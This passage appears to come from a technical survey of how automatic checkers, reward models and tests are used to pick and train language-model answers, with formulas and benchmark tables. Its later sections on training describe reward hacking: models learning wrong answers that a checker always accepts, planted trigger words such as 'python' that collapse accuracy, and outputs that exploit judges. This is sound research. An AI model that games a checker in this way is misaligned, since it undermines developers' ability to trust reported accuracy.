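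Other models and subjects showed the same pattern. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checking needed 4 times the compute to match voting on the 2025 AIME and 16 times for a gain of 2.5%. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on GPQA, a 2.5% gain took 256 times the compute. Checking helped more on hard problems. On the hardest MATH problems, it solved up to 30% more than voting did, and on the 2024 AIME it nearly doubled the small Llama model's success rate, at 256 times the compute. Unlike voting, a good checker can choose a correct answer that is less common than a wrong one.

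Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to compute^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to compute^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split would be about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. Shi and Jin likewise found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution, because correct answers to hard problems are sparse.

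The best way to divide a budget between new candidates and judge calls depends on the judges as well as the size of the budget. Iyengar compared several rules for dividing it with the best choice in hindsight, counting a judge call the same as a new candidate. The figures are averages over a range of budgets.

| Rule | Loss on MATH-500 | Loss on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one judge call | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
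| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |

Always making nine calls was the worst of these rules because the same money could have bought more candidates. This was true even on GPQA, where extra calls improved precision. Iyengar's own method estimates the judges' errors from a small set of labelled tasks. When it modelled the correlation between calls, it lost at most 0.11 points on either benchmark.

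### Weighting weak judges

A majority vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) introduced Weaver, which weights judges and reward models by their estimated reliability. They used 33 checkers with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the individual checkers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. The combined score that Iyengar tested for best-of-n comes from Weaver.

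A developer with plenty of labelled answers could measure every checker's t and f directly. Weaver instead estimates them mainly from how often the checkers agree. If checkers i and j make independent mistakes, the probability that both accept a candidate is

P(both accept) = p × t_i × t_j + (1 − p) × f_i × f_j

The system can measure the left side without knowing which candidates are correct. It estimates p from labels for about 1% of the questions, then searches for the values of t and f that best fit all pairs of checkers. After discarding the least useful checkers, it combines the remaining verdicts with Bayes' theorem. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by that checker's t/f, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). A checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 multiplies the odds by 18 when it accepts, while one with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5 multiplies them by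 only 1.2.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with 100 candidates per question from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote among candidates | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models without weights did worse than taking the most common answer with no checker. Weighting the scores closed most of the gap to coverage. Running all the checkers takes a lot of compute, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate their combined score kept about 98% of the accuracy.

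These results may not carry over to every set of questions. The researchers report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but Iyengar got only about 43% using the released scores on a larger set of 646 GPQA questions. The paper also describes fitting separate weights for groups of questions sorted by their share of correct candidates, a share that a developer wouldn't know for new questions.

Weaver's formulas assume that checkers make independent mistakes once the correctness of the candidate is fixed. If two checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy would explain, so the method can give both too much weight. It then multiplies their likelihood ratios as if each were new evidence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble on a very difficult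 set of competition problems because so few candidates were correct.

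## Better generators, stricter thresholds and sharper tests

Combining judges makes better use of the verdicts a system already has. A developer can also improve the generator, raise the score a candidate needs to pass, or build a checker that finds more errors. All of these affect the odds that an accepted answer is correct, which equal p/(1 − p) × t/f.

When correct answers are rare, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are close to pt/f. Doubling the base rate and halving the false acceptance rate then improve precision almost equally. Doubling the base rate also halves the number of samples the system needs, because it gets one correct acceptance per 1/(tp) samples on average, whatever f is. The table starts from a base rate of one in 1,000, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

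| Change | Precision | Samples per correct acceptance | Wrong acceptances per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1,111 | 56 |
| Double p | 3.5% | 556 | 28 |
| Halve f | 3.5% | 1,111 | 28 |
| Halve both f and t | 1.8% | 2,222 | 56 |

If a candidate costs g to write and v to check, each correct acceptance costs (g + v)/(tp). A generator that doubles p lowers that cost as long as it costs less than 2g + v per candidate. A better checker always adds to the cost, but it may add very little. If writing a candidate costs ten times as much as checking it, tripling the cost of checking raises the total by only 18%.

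Raising precision from 1.8% to 50% requires a 56-fold improvement in the odds, which takes nearly six doublings of p, nearly six halvings of f, or a mix of the two.

### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

The table assumes that f stays the same when the generator improves, but f may rise. Iyengar found that unit tests accept more of a strong model's wrong programs, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same with language models as checkers. They had 15 models judge each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its f rose from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6. If t stays the same, the odds that a candidate is correct must also rise by a factor of 2.6 to keep precision the same. A base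 rate of 10% would have to rise to about 22%.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors that a checker can spot. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake.

A weaker generator can therefore come close to a stronger one after checking. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. The 15 models solved these fairly easy problems 70% to 80% of the time on average, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where correct answers are rare. Across whole sets of problems, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model.

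Using a larger model as the checker also helped least on the hardest problems and on answers from the strongest generators, where developers most need help. In these cases, GPT-4o improved results by little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the generator's. When checkers wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

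### When a stricter threshold helps

A stricter threshold lowers both f and t, so it raises precision only while t/f rises. This happens when the candidates it newly rejects are correct less often than the candidates that passed before. The next table uses the normally distributed scores from the discussion of best-of-n, with a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 3 for correct ones, and a base rate of one in 1,000. The last column adds a blind spot by giving one wrong answer in 1,000 the same score distribution as a correct answer.

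| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Samples per correct acceptance | Precision | Precision with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 90% | 1,107 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 2,000 | 27% | 21% |
| 4 | 16% | 6,300 | 83% | 46% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 44,000 | 99% | 50% |

A stricter threshold is worthwhile when the checker has no blind spot, because f falls much faster than t. With the blind spot, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 takes seven times as many samples and gains only four points. By then almost all the wrong answers that pass come from the blind spot, and a stricter threshold rejects them at the same rate as correct answers.

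A strict threshold also requires enough attempts. Iyengar measured this on SWE-bench Verified, using 22 patches for each of 492 issues and a language model that estimated the probability that each patch was right. With one patch per issue and no filter, the system resolved 32.5% of issues. When it submitted the patch only if the estimated probability was at least 0.5, it resolved 25.1%.

With a single attempt, the success rate is p without a filter and tp with one, so a filter can never raise it. This filter rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the system had no other patch to submit. The benchmark counts a missing patch as a failure, though a user might prefer no patch to a bad one.

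More attempts change the choice between a lenient and a strict threshold because the system can replace a correct patch that it rejected. In an invented example, 30% of candidates are correct. The lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct candidates and 60% of wrong ones, while the strict threshold accepts 70% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | No filter | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
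|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| 2 | 30% | 37% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 49% |
| 16 | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The strict threshold has the highest ceiling but often accepts nothing in one or two attempts. On the real patches, Iyengar's planner likewise chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

If the system has to submit something, it may not need a threshold. Submitting the highest-scoring patch beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 1.8 points with one attempt and by 4.4 points with 16. Part of that advantage comes from never returning an empty answer.

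A threshold also needs resetting when the generator changes. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A developer can correct for that by adjusting the threshold, but this isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails programs.

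### Tests that make candidates disagree

Lowering f without lowering t requires a checker that finds errors the old one missed. For programs, this means testing them on inputs that make wrong programs fail, which random inputs rarely do. If a wrong program fails on one valid input in 10,000, 512 random inputs have about a 5% chance of including one that exposes it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to search for such inputs. The model receives a programming problem and two candidate programs. It can run both programs, look at their outputs and try again before writing a short program that produces an input. The search succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and the two candidates give different outputs. At least one candidate must then be wrong, assuming the input has only one correct output.

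The system runs all the candidates on every input. For each input, it groups candidates with identical outputs and gives one vote to every candidate in the largest group. It then submits the candidate with the most votes. This doesn't require knowing the right output, which is often as hard to find as a solution to the whole problem.

To train the searcher, the researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 successful searches by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an input that separated the two programs, 0 for a valid input that didn't, and −1 for an invalid one.

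The next table shows success when Qwen3-30B generates 64 candidates per problem. The last three columns use up to 512 tests or inputs per problem. USACO, OJBench and ICPC-Eval are also sets of contest problems, and the researchers assembled the CodeForces set from recent contests on that site. OJBench and ICPC-Eval are harder than USACO and LiveCodeBench.

| Problems | Random candidate | Model-written tests with outputs (CodeRM) | Random inputs | Searched inputs |
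|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 71.4% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 31.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 42.3% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

Searched inputs did best on every set, but some of the differences are small. On OJBench, they beat random inputs by about 2 of 232 problems, or about 10 with a larger generator, Qwen3-235B. The paper reports that searching helped most on hard OJBench problems, but those figures are difficult to use because no weighted average of the easy, medium and hard results gives the overall scores in the table.

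Every method had the same number of inputs, but the methods used different amounts of compute. The searcher needs a separate run of several steps for each input, while a single program can generate many random inputs. Training made each search more productive. With 64 inputs and candidates from Qwen3-235B, the trained model raised success on OJBench from 37.1% to 47.3%, while an untrained model more than seven times its size reached 43.2%.

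An input on which two programs give different outputs doesn't show which one is right, so voting still selects a wrong program when most candidates share its mistake. Cho and Wang (2026) give the same warning about their own method in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*. The method removes programs that fail the public examples, analyses the rest over whole ranges of inputs, groups those that behave identically, and picks from the largest group. With ten candidates, this raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench, without further model calls. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) also compares programs' behaviour without further model calls.

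Tests with expected outputs remove the need for a vote, but those outputs have to be right. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a generator that writes tests for each candidate program in turn. The system pools the tests and submits the program that passes the most. During training, the system can check generated tests against a known correct solution, but it has no such solution for a new problem.

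Inputs found by search can also reveal mistakes in a benchmark. Ma and colleagues describe two programs that had passed all of a problem's official tests but returned different answers, 159 and 167, for the same list of seven numbers. The program that returned 167 had ignored one of the problem's rules.

### Looking for specific errors

A written proof can't be run on test inputs, so Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, split the check into two tasks. One model searches the proof for possible errors, and another judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They expected the second task to be easier than judging a whole proof, because the model is given the exact place to check.

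The model searches for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, so that it considers both the overall argument and individual steps. A second model judges each proposed error 16 times, labelling it unreal, minor or substantial each time. The proof's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and the system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

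Taking the largest number makes sense because one serious error invalidates a proof. It also means that many false alarms can cause the system to reject a correct proof. If the second model wrongly confirmed each false alarm 2% of the time, independently, a correct proof with 20 false alarms would be rejected 33% of the time. The threshold therefore has to be high, and the developer has to measure how often correct proofs reach it.

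Nie and colleagues aimed to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of correct ones. In one experiment, they chose the threshold with 100 correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. None of these problems appeared in the test set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the 100 correct solutions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
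2. Choose the largest acceptable rejection rate for correct solutions, τ, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, here 10%.
3. Find the smallest k for which the chance of at least k successes in 100 trials, each with success probability 1 − τ, is no more than 10%.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score and reject only proofs that score above it.

For a τ of 5%, k is 99, so at most one of the 100 correct solutions can score above the threshold. Allowing five would be too many, since five rejections in 100 would often occur even if the true rejection rate were above 5%. For a τ of 10%, k is 95.

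The researchers compared this method with a vote in which the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judged each whole proof 16 times. The last column applies the measured rates to a hypothetical pool in which one proof in 100 is correct.

| Limit on rejecting correct proofs | Method | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected | Accepted proofs per correct one, at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
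| 5% | Voting on the whole proof | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 | 100 |
| 5% | Looking for specific errors | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 | 24 |
| 10% | Voting on the whole proof | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 | 72 |
| 10% | Looking for specific errors | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 | 21 |

The zero for voting exaggerates the difference. At least two of the 100 correct solutions had received 16 out of 16 votes for rejection, so the threshold was 16 and no proof could score above it. When the researchers chose thresholds on the test set itself, still with a 5% limit, voting rejected 38% of the wrong proofs and the search for specific errors rejected 70%. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 left voting's result about the same.

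Another weakness of the Putnam test set is that its correct proofs are official solutions and its wrong ones came from models, so differences in style may have helped both methods. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the proofs, the gap was smaller, with 69% for voting and 85% for the search. The search used about 187,000 tokens per proof on that set, but it also beat voting when both had the same token budget.

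The researchers also trained the second model to judge proposed errors. With a 5% limit and thresholds again chosen on the test set, the method then rejected about 90% of the wrong Putnam proofs. At a base rate of 1%, most accepted proofs would still be wrong. This follows from keeping t high, which is right when the generator might never find another correct proof, but not when it can easily write one.

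Dividing a judgment into parts can also help rank answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improves best-of-n selection for long tasks such as software work by scoring each criterion separately, using a finer scale and repeating the evaluation.

### Planning from a small labelled pilot

Which of these changes to make depends on p, t and f, which a developer can measure. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, starts with a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 candidates per task. The developer records which candidates are correct and which ones the checker accepts. From these counts, the planner estimates how the three rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often repeated judge calls make the same mistakes.

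It then goes through a list of options, such as a different generator, a mixture of two, a stricter threshold or more judge calls. For a single generator with a budget B per task, the number of candidates it can afford is

n = B / (c + kv), rounded down

where c is the cost of a candidate, v the cost of a judge call and k the number of calls per candidate. The planner calculates the expected success rate for each option with the formulas for resampling or best-of-n, averages over tasks, and picks the highest.

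Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each collection and tested the chosen option on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the best option in hindsight, averaged over several budgets or numbers of attempts.

| Setting | Planner | Fixed rule | Loss from the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated checker | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
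| SWE-bench Verified, model as judge | 0.33 | Always use a threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model | 0.94 |
| CodeContests, simulated checker | 0.82 | Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.78 |
| CodeContests, public tests, same price per token for all models | 0.50 | Always use the strongest model | 0 |

The 12-point loss on MATH comes from small budgets. One sample from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model required about eight units, so with a budget of four the rule drew no samples. The planner drew three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. A developer would not need a planner to notice that the rule had returned nothing, and at large budgets the rule was close to the best option.

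Fixed rules won in the last two rows. The difference from the rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues is negligible, and the same rule was ahead by 0.01 points for model judges on MATH-500. Using the strongest model was clearly better when all models had the same price per token or when prices rose only with the square root of model size. One model was then the best choice throughout, so there was nothing to plan. In the third row, the planner's lead of 0.32 points could be due to chance.

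The planner only needs to rank the options correctly, so errors that favour one option matter more than errors that affect all of them alike. On MATH, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 11 points on average, but most of that error was shared by all options. On SWE-bench Verified, one version of the planner used a single t for all issues and did not account for the judge being more lenient on easy ones. It chose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts and lost 2.36 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold lost. Treating generators as independent led to a predicted gain of 5 points from mixing Llama-3-8B with Gemma-7B on MATH, but the actual gain was 1.6 because the two models mostly fail on the same problems.

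A pilot is least informative where correct answers are rarest. With 32 candidates per task, a task with a base rate of one in 1,000 yields no correct answer 97% of the time, so it usually looks the same as a task the generator can never solve. The planner has to guess how many tasks of each kind there are from the pattern of results across all the tasks.

The estimates also apply only to the generator in the pilot. Iyengar tried to forecast the coverage of a pool of 175 coding agents from small pilots of the oldest ones. Every method's forecast was far too low because the later agents were much stronger. He recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the generator changes, including after further training.

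## Training on what the checker accepts

Developers also use a checker's verdicts to train the next version of the generator. They either train it to imitate the accepted answers or use reinforcement learning, which often rewards each answer relative to others in the same group.

### Repeated rounds of imitation

Suppose imitation works perfectly, so that the new generator writes each answer exactly as often as it appeared among the old generator's accepted answers. The new base rate is then the old precision, and every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f:

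odds after k rounds = p/(1 − p) × (t/f)^k

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 1.8% after one round of training, 24% after two and 85% after three. Filtering with one, two or three independent judges who must all accept gives the same figures. In the first round, 98% of the training data is wrong, yet training on it makes correct answers 18 times as common. Imitation improves the generator whenever t is larger than f, even if most accepted answers are wrong.

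The calculation assumes that the checker accepts wrong answers at random, so a wrong answer that passes in one round has only a 5% chance of passing in the next. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate and divides the result by the average acceptance rate. The next table adds one kind of wrong answer that the checker always accepts. At the start, it makes up one candidate in 10,000, a tenth of the share of correct answers.

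| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong, always accepted | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 2.9% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 86.1% | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 22.3% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 45.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 95.1% | under 0.1% |

The random errors are almost gone after four rounds. After that, the ratio of always-accepted errors to correct answers grows by about 11% every round, because the checker still rejects a tenth of the correct answers. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady progress, from 5% at the start to 91% after four rounds and more than 99% after fifty.

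Wrong answers of a given kind outgrow correct answers only if the checker accepts them at a higher rate. If the checker accepted every correct answer, wrong answers that always pass would grow equally fast, and the correct share would settle at 91%. If the checker always rejected the same tenth of correct answers, perhaps because of their format, one round of filtering would remove those, and the correct share would settle at 90%. Wrong answers that passed only half the time would die out.

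Real training also works from a limited number of candidates. With 100 candidates for this task, the checker accepts about five wrong ones and has only a 9% chance of accepting any correct ones, so the generator would usually learn only mistakes. To get the growth in the table, a developer needs thousands of candidates per task, or a generator that applies what it learns on easier tasks to harder ones.

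### How many candidates to draw for training data

Drawing more candidates per task finds accepted answers to harder tasks, but the previous sections gave reasons to distrust an answer that passes only after many failures. Rao and colleagues state a proposition about how this affects training data. For tasks that enter the data only when the number of attempts reaches N, they assume that the checker accepts one candidate in N. The expected share of accepted answers to these tasks that are wrong then rises with N.

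The formulas above show how fast. If the checker accepts every correct answer and its overall acceptance rate on the task is 1/N, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

f(N − 1)/(1 − f)

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong solutions (f = 0.05) and one attempt in N passes, the expected share of accepted solutions that are wrong is 5% for N = 2, 16% for 4, 37% for 8 and 79% for 16. It reaches 100% at N = 20, because wrong acceptances alone would produce one pass in 20. One pass in N attempts is only a rough estimate of a task's acceptance rate, so a developer can conclude less from a single task than these figures suggest. The human experts who re-examined accepted solutions found that the wrong share rose more slowly, from 28% after two attempts to 49% after five to eight.

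The proposition concerns the answers that extra attempts add. These include more mistakes, but also correct solutions to problems that the generator could not otherwise learn from, so only a training experiment can show whether they help overall. Rao and colleagues ran one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In each of several rounds, they drew N solutions to each mathematics problem and paired the one that the checker scored highest, as the preferred answer, with a random failed one. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

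| Model | Before training | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

More candidates lowered accuracy only for Llama, by one percentage point, although 16 candidates yielded three times as many training pairs as two. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B and hardly changed for Qwen3-8B. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, 16 candidates beat two in all three training setups. The researchers also trained Llama on 5,000 pairs for each number of candidates, to separate the quality of the data from its quantity. Scores were flat, at 21.3% with two or four candidates and 21.4% with eight or 16, although the paper describes a decline at 16. The results support drawing few candidates because it saves time, since 16 took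 about five times as long to process as two, but they are weak evidence that late acceptances damage training.

In another test, the researchers replaced the official answer to 20% of the problems with "0", so the checker always accepted that wrong answer for those problems. An answer matched the false label in 28.1% of samples with 16 candidates per problem, compared with 4.3% with two. Still, Llama was more accurate after four rounds with 16 candidates (19.1%) than with two (12.7%). Rao and colleagues attribute the low score with two candidates to a shortage of training pairs, but the false labels had removed only 12% of the pairs, and two candidates worked well with correct labels.

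Even with a perfect checker, the rarer a correct answer is, the more training must change the model to make it give that answer reliably. The researchers prove that when a correct answer appears once in N attempts, the required change grows with the logarithm of N. They measured this change as the KL divergence from the original model and found that it rose from 0.0031 with two candidates to 0.0071 with 16.

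Their own method, PACE, draws two candidates. If both are wrong, the system gives the model a failed solution and the official answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. The system then removes the final answer and keeps the correction only if the model reaches the official answer again from the reasoning alone. PACE reached 22.2% on Llama and about matched drawing 16 candidates on the Qwen models, at a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. With the false labels it ended at 20.4%, the best of the three methods. Skipping the final test lowered Llama's accuracy to 21.0%. But PACE needs an official answer for every problem, so it can't be used where the checker is the only way to judge correctness.

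### Rewards relative to a group

Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers now underpins most open reasoning models, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in training. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator writes a group of answers to one task, often eight, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

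advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the checker accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If it accepts four, those four get 1 each and the other four get −1. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the generator.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how accuracy changes under this method when the checker makes random mistakes. In their simplest model, all correct answers have the same chance of passing, and so do all wrong ones. A correct answer earns t on average and a wrong one f, so their average advantages differ by (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training changes the log-odds of a correct answer in proportion to p(1 − p) times this difference, and p itself changes by a further factor of p(1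 − p):

rate of change of p = η × (t − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ = √(s(1 − s)), and s = tp + f(1 − p) is the share of answers that the checker accepts. Every factor in the equation other than t − f is positive, so accuracy rises towards 100% if t is larger than f, falls towards zero if t is smaller, and has no tendency to move if they are equal. Checker errors that leave t above f therefore change how fast the generator learns, but not its final accuracy. Progress stops if p is exactly zero, since the checker then has no correct answer to reward. As with imitation, keeping t above f is much easier for a checker than reaching a precision above 50%.

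Wrong acceptances slow learning most when correct answers are rare. The table shows how many times slower p changes with f = 0.05 than with f = 0, for t = 0.9. The last column shows the result of the same reasoning for groups of eight, using each group's standard deviation.

| Base rate (p) | Slowdown in the equation | Slowdown with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 times | 1.06 times |
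| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 2.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.001 | 7.8 times | 1.1 times |

The eightfold slowdown in the last row comes almost entirely from σ. The equation describes very large groups, where σ is only 0.03 if the checker accepts almost nothing, so a rare accepted answer would get an advantage of about 33. Even a few wrong acceptances raise σ to 0.22 and reduce that advantage. In a group of eight, an accepted answer can get an advantage of at most 2.65, so wrong acceptances can reduce it by much less. The slowdown grows with group size and is about 1.9 times for groups of 64.

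These figures describe the average update, but individual updates in small groups are very noisy. With a base rate of one in 1,000 and the same checker, about 34% of groups of eight contain an accepted wrong answer and only 0.7% contain an accepted correct one, a ratio of about 47 to 1. If the checker accepted no wrong answers (f = 0), more than 99% of groups would provide no training signal, and the rest would all contain an accepted correct answer.

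Learning is still possible because the checker's mistakes can cancel out. A wrong answer gains when the checker accepts it and loses when the checker accepts another answer in its group, so its average advantage is close to zero (−0.002). A correct answer's average advantage is 2.1. But the mistakes cancel out only over many groups, and only if the checker accepts a different wrong answer each time.

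Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while adding random errors to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when t was larger than f and fell when t was smaller. Within the length of the experiment, the errors also lowered the accuracy the model reached, as well as delaying learning. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 20.8% with clean rewards. With t − f = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and with this penalty the final accuracy also depends on t − f, however long training lasts.

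### Errors that repeat

When a generator is trained on groups of answers, the effect of a 5% false acceptance rate depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. If the checker accepts every answer on one task in 20, all the answers in a group get the same reward on those tasks. Every advantage is then zero, so the generator learns nothing from these tasks but isn't misled either.

Suppose instead that one particular wrong answer makes up 5% of the wrong candidates on a task and always passes. About 34% of groups of eight again contain an accepted wrong answer, but it is always the same one, so the updates add up instead of cancelling. The generator writes this answer more often, which raises f until it exceeds t. With perfect imitation, the base rate would rise from 0.1% to 1.8%, then fall to 1.6% and 1.4%. With random errors at the same initial rate, it would have reached 85%. The two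 cases have the same error rate before training, so measuring it then doesn't show which one applies. Rad and colleagues allow t and f to change over time, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

Gupta and Joshi found the same division across the studies they surveyed. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while accepted wrong answers that the generator could learn to produce made accuracy stall or collapse. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the calculation above, in which a wrong answer must pass more often than a correct one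 to take over. The outcome also depended on how often the model used the trigger before training.

Such triggers have emerged during training without researchers planting them. When a judge gave too much credit to the opening phrases of a reasoned answer, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. As the sections on best-of-n described, selection can favor answers that exploit a reward model's errors. Training can take this further because it makes those answers more common.

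Random errors are sometimes harmful. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although t − f was 0.4 on average and the equation predicts only slower learning. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, where t equals f and the equation predicts no change. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the training method may strengthen behaviors that already help it. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so even findings they agree on are limited evidence about other models.

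### A preregistered test with real unit tests

Most of these experiments added errors artificially. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead used the mistakes of an existing test suite. Zhang chose the main analyses before collecting the data. Two copies of each model trained with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, in groups of eight answers per task. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated this comparison five times for each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

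For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the copy trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training than the other copy. On 292 new tasks, scored by extended tests, it did 0.2 points worse. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. Both copies improved during training, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small difference.

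The original tests did accept wrong programs, though fewer than a simple comparison of the test suites suggests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because the extended tests contained errors or used invalid inputs. For the other two models, 45% and 63% of such programs were definitely wrong.

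In 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extended ones, so all the positive advantages in those groups went to programs that failed the stricter tests. The share of rewards going to such programs did not grow during the 400 training steps, nor in new 800-step runs with two of the models. For one of those two, a rise of about four percentage points could easily have gone undetected in the longer runs. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate cheating.

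The arithmetic of repeated filtering helps explain this stability. The original tests accept nearly every correct program and always accept certain wrong ones. Both earn the same reward, so training favours neither. These wrong programs would become more common relative to correct ones only if the tests often rejected correct programs.

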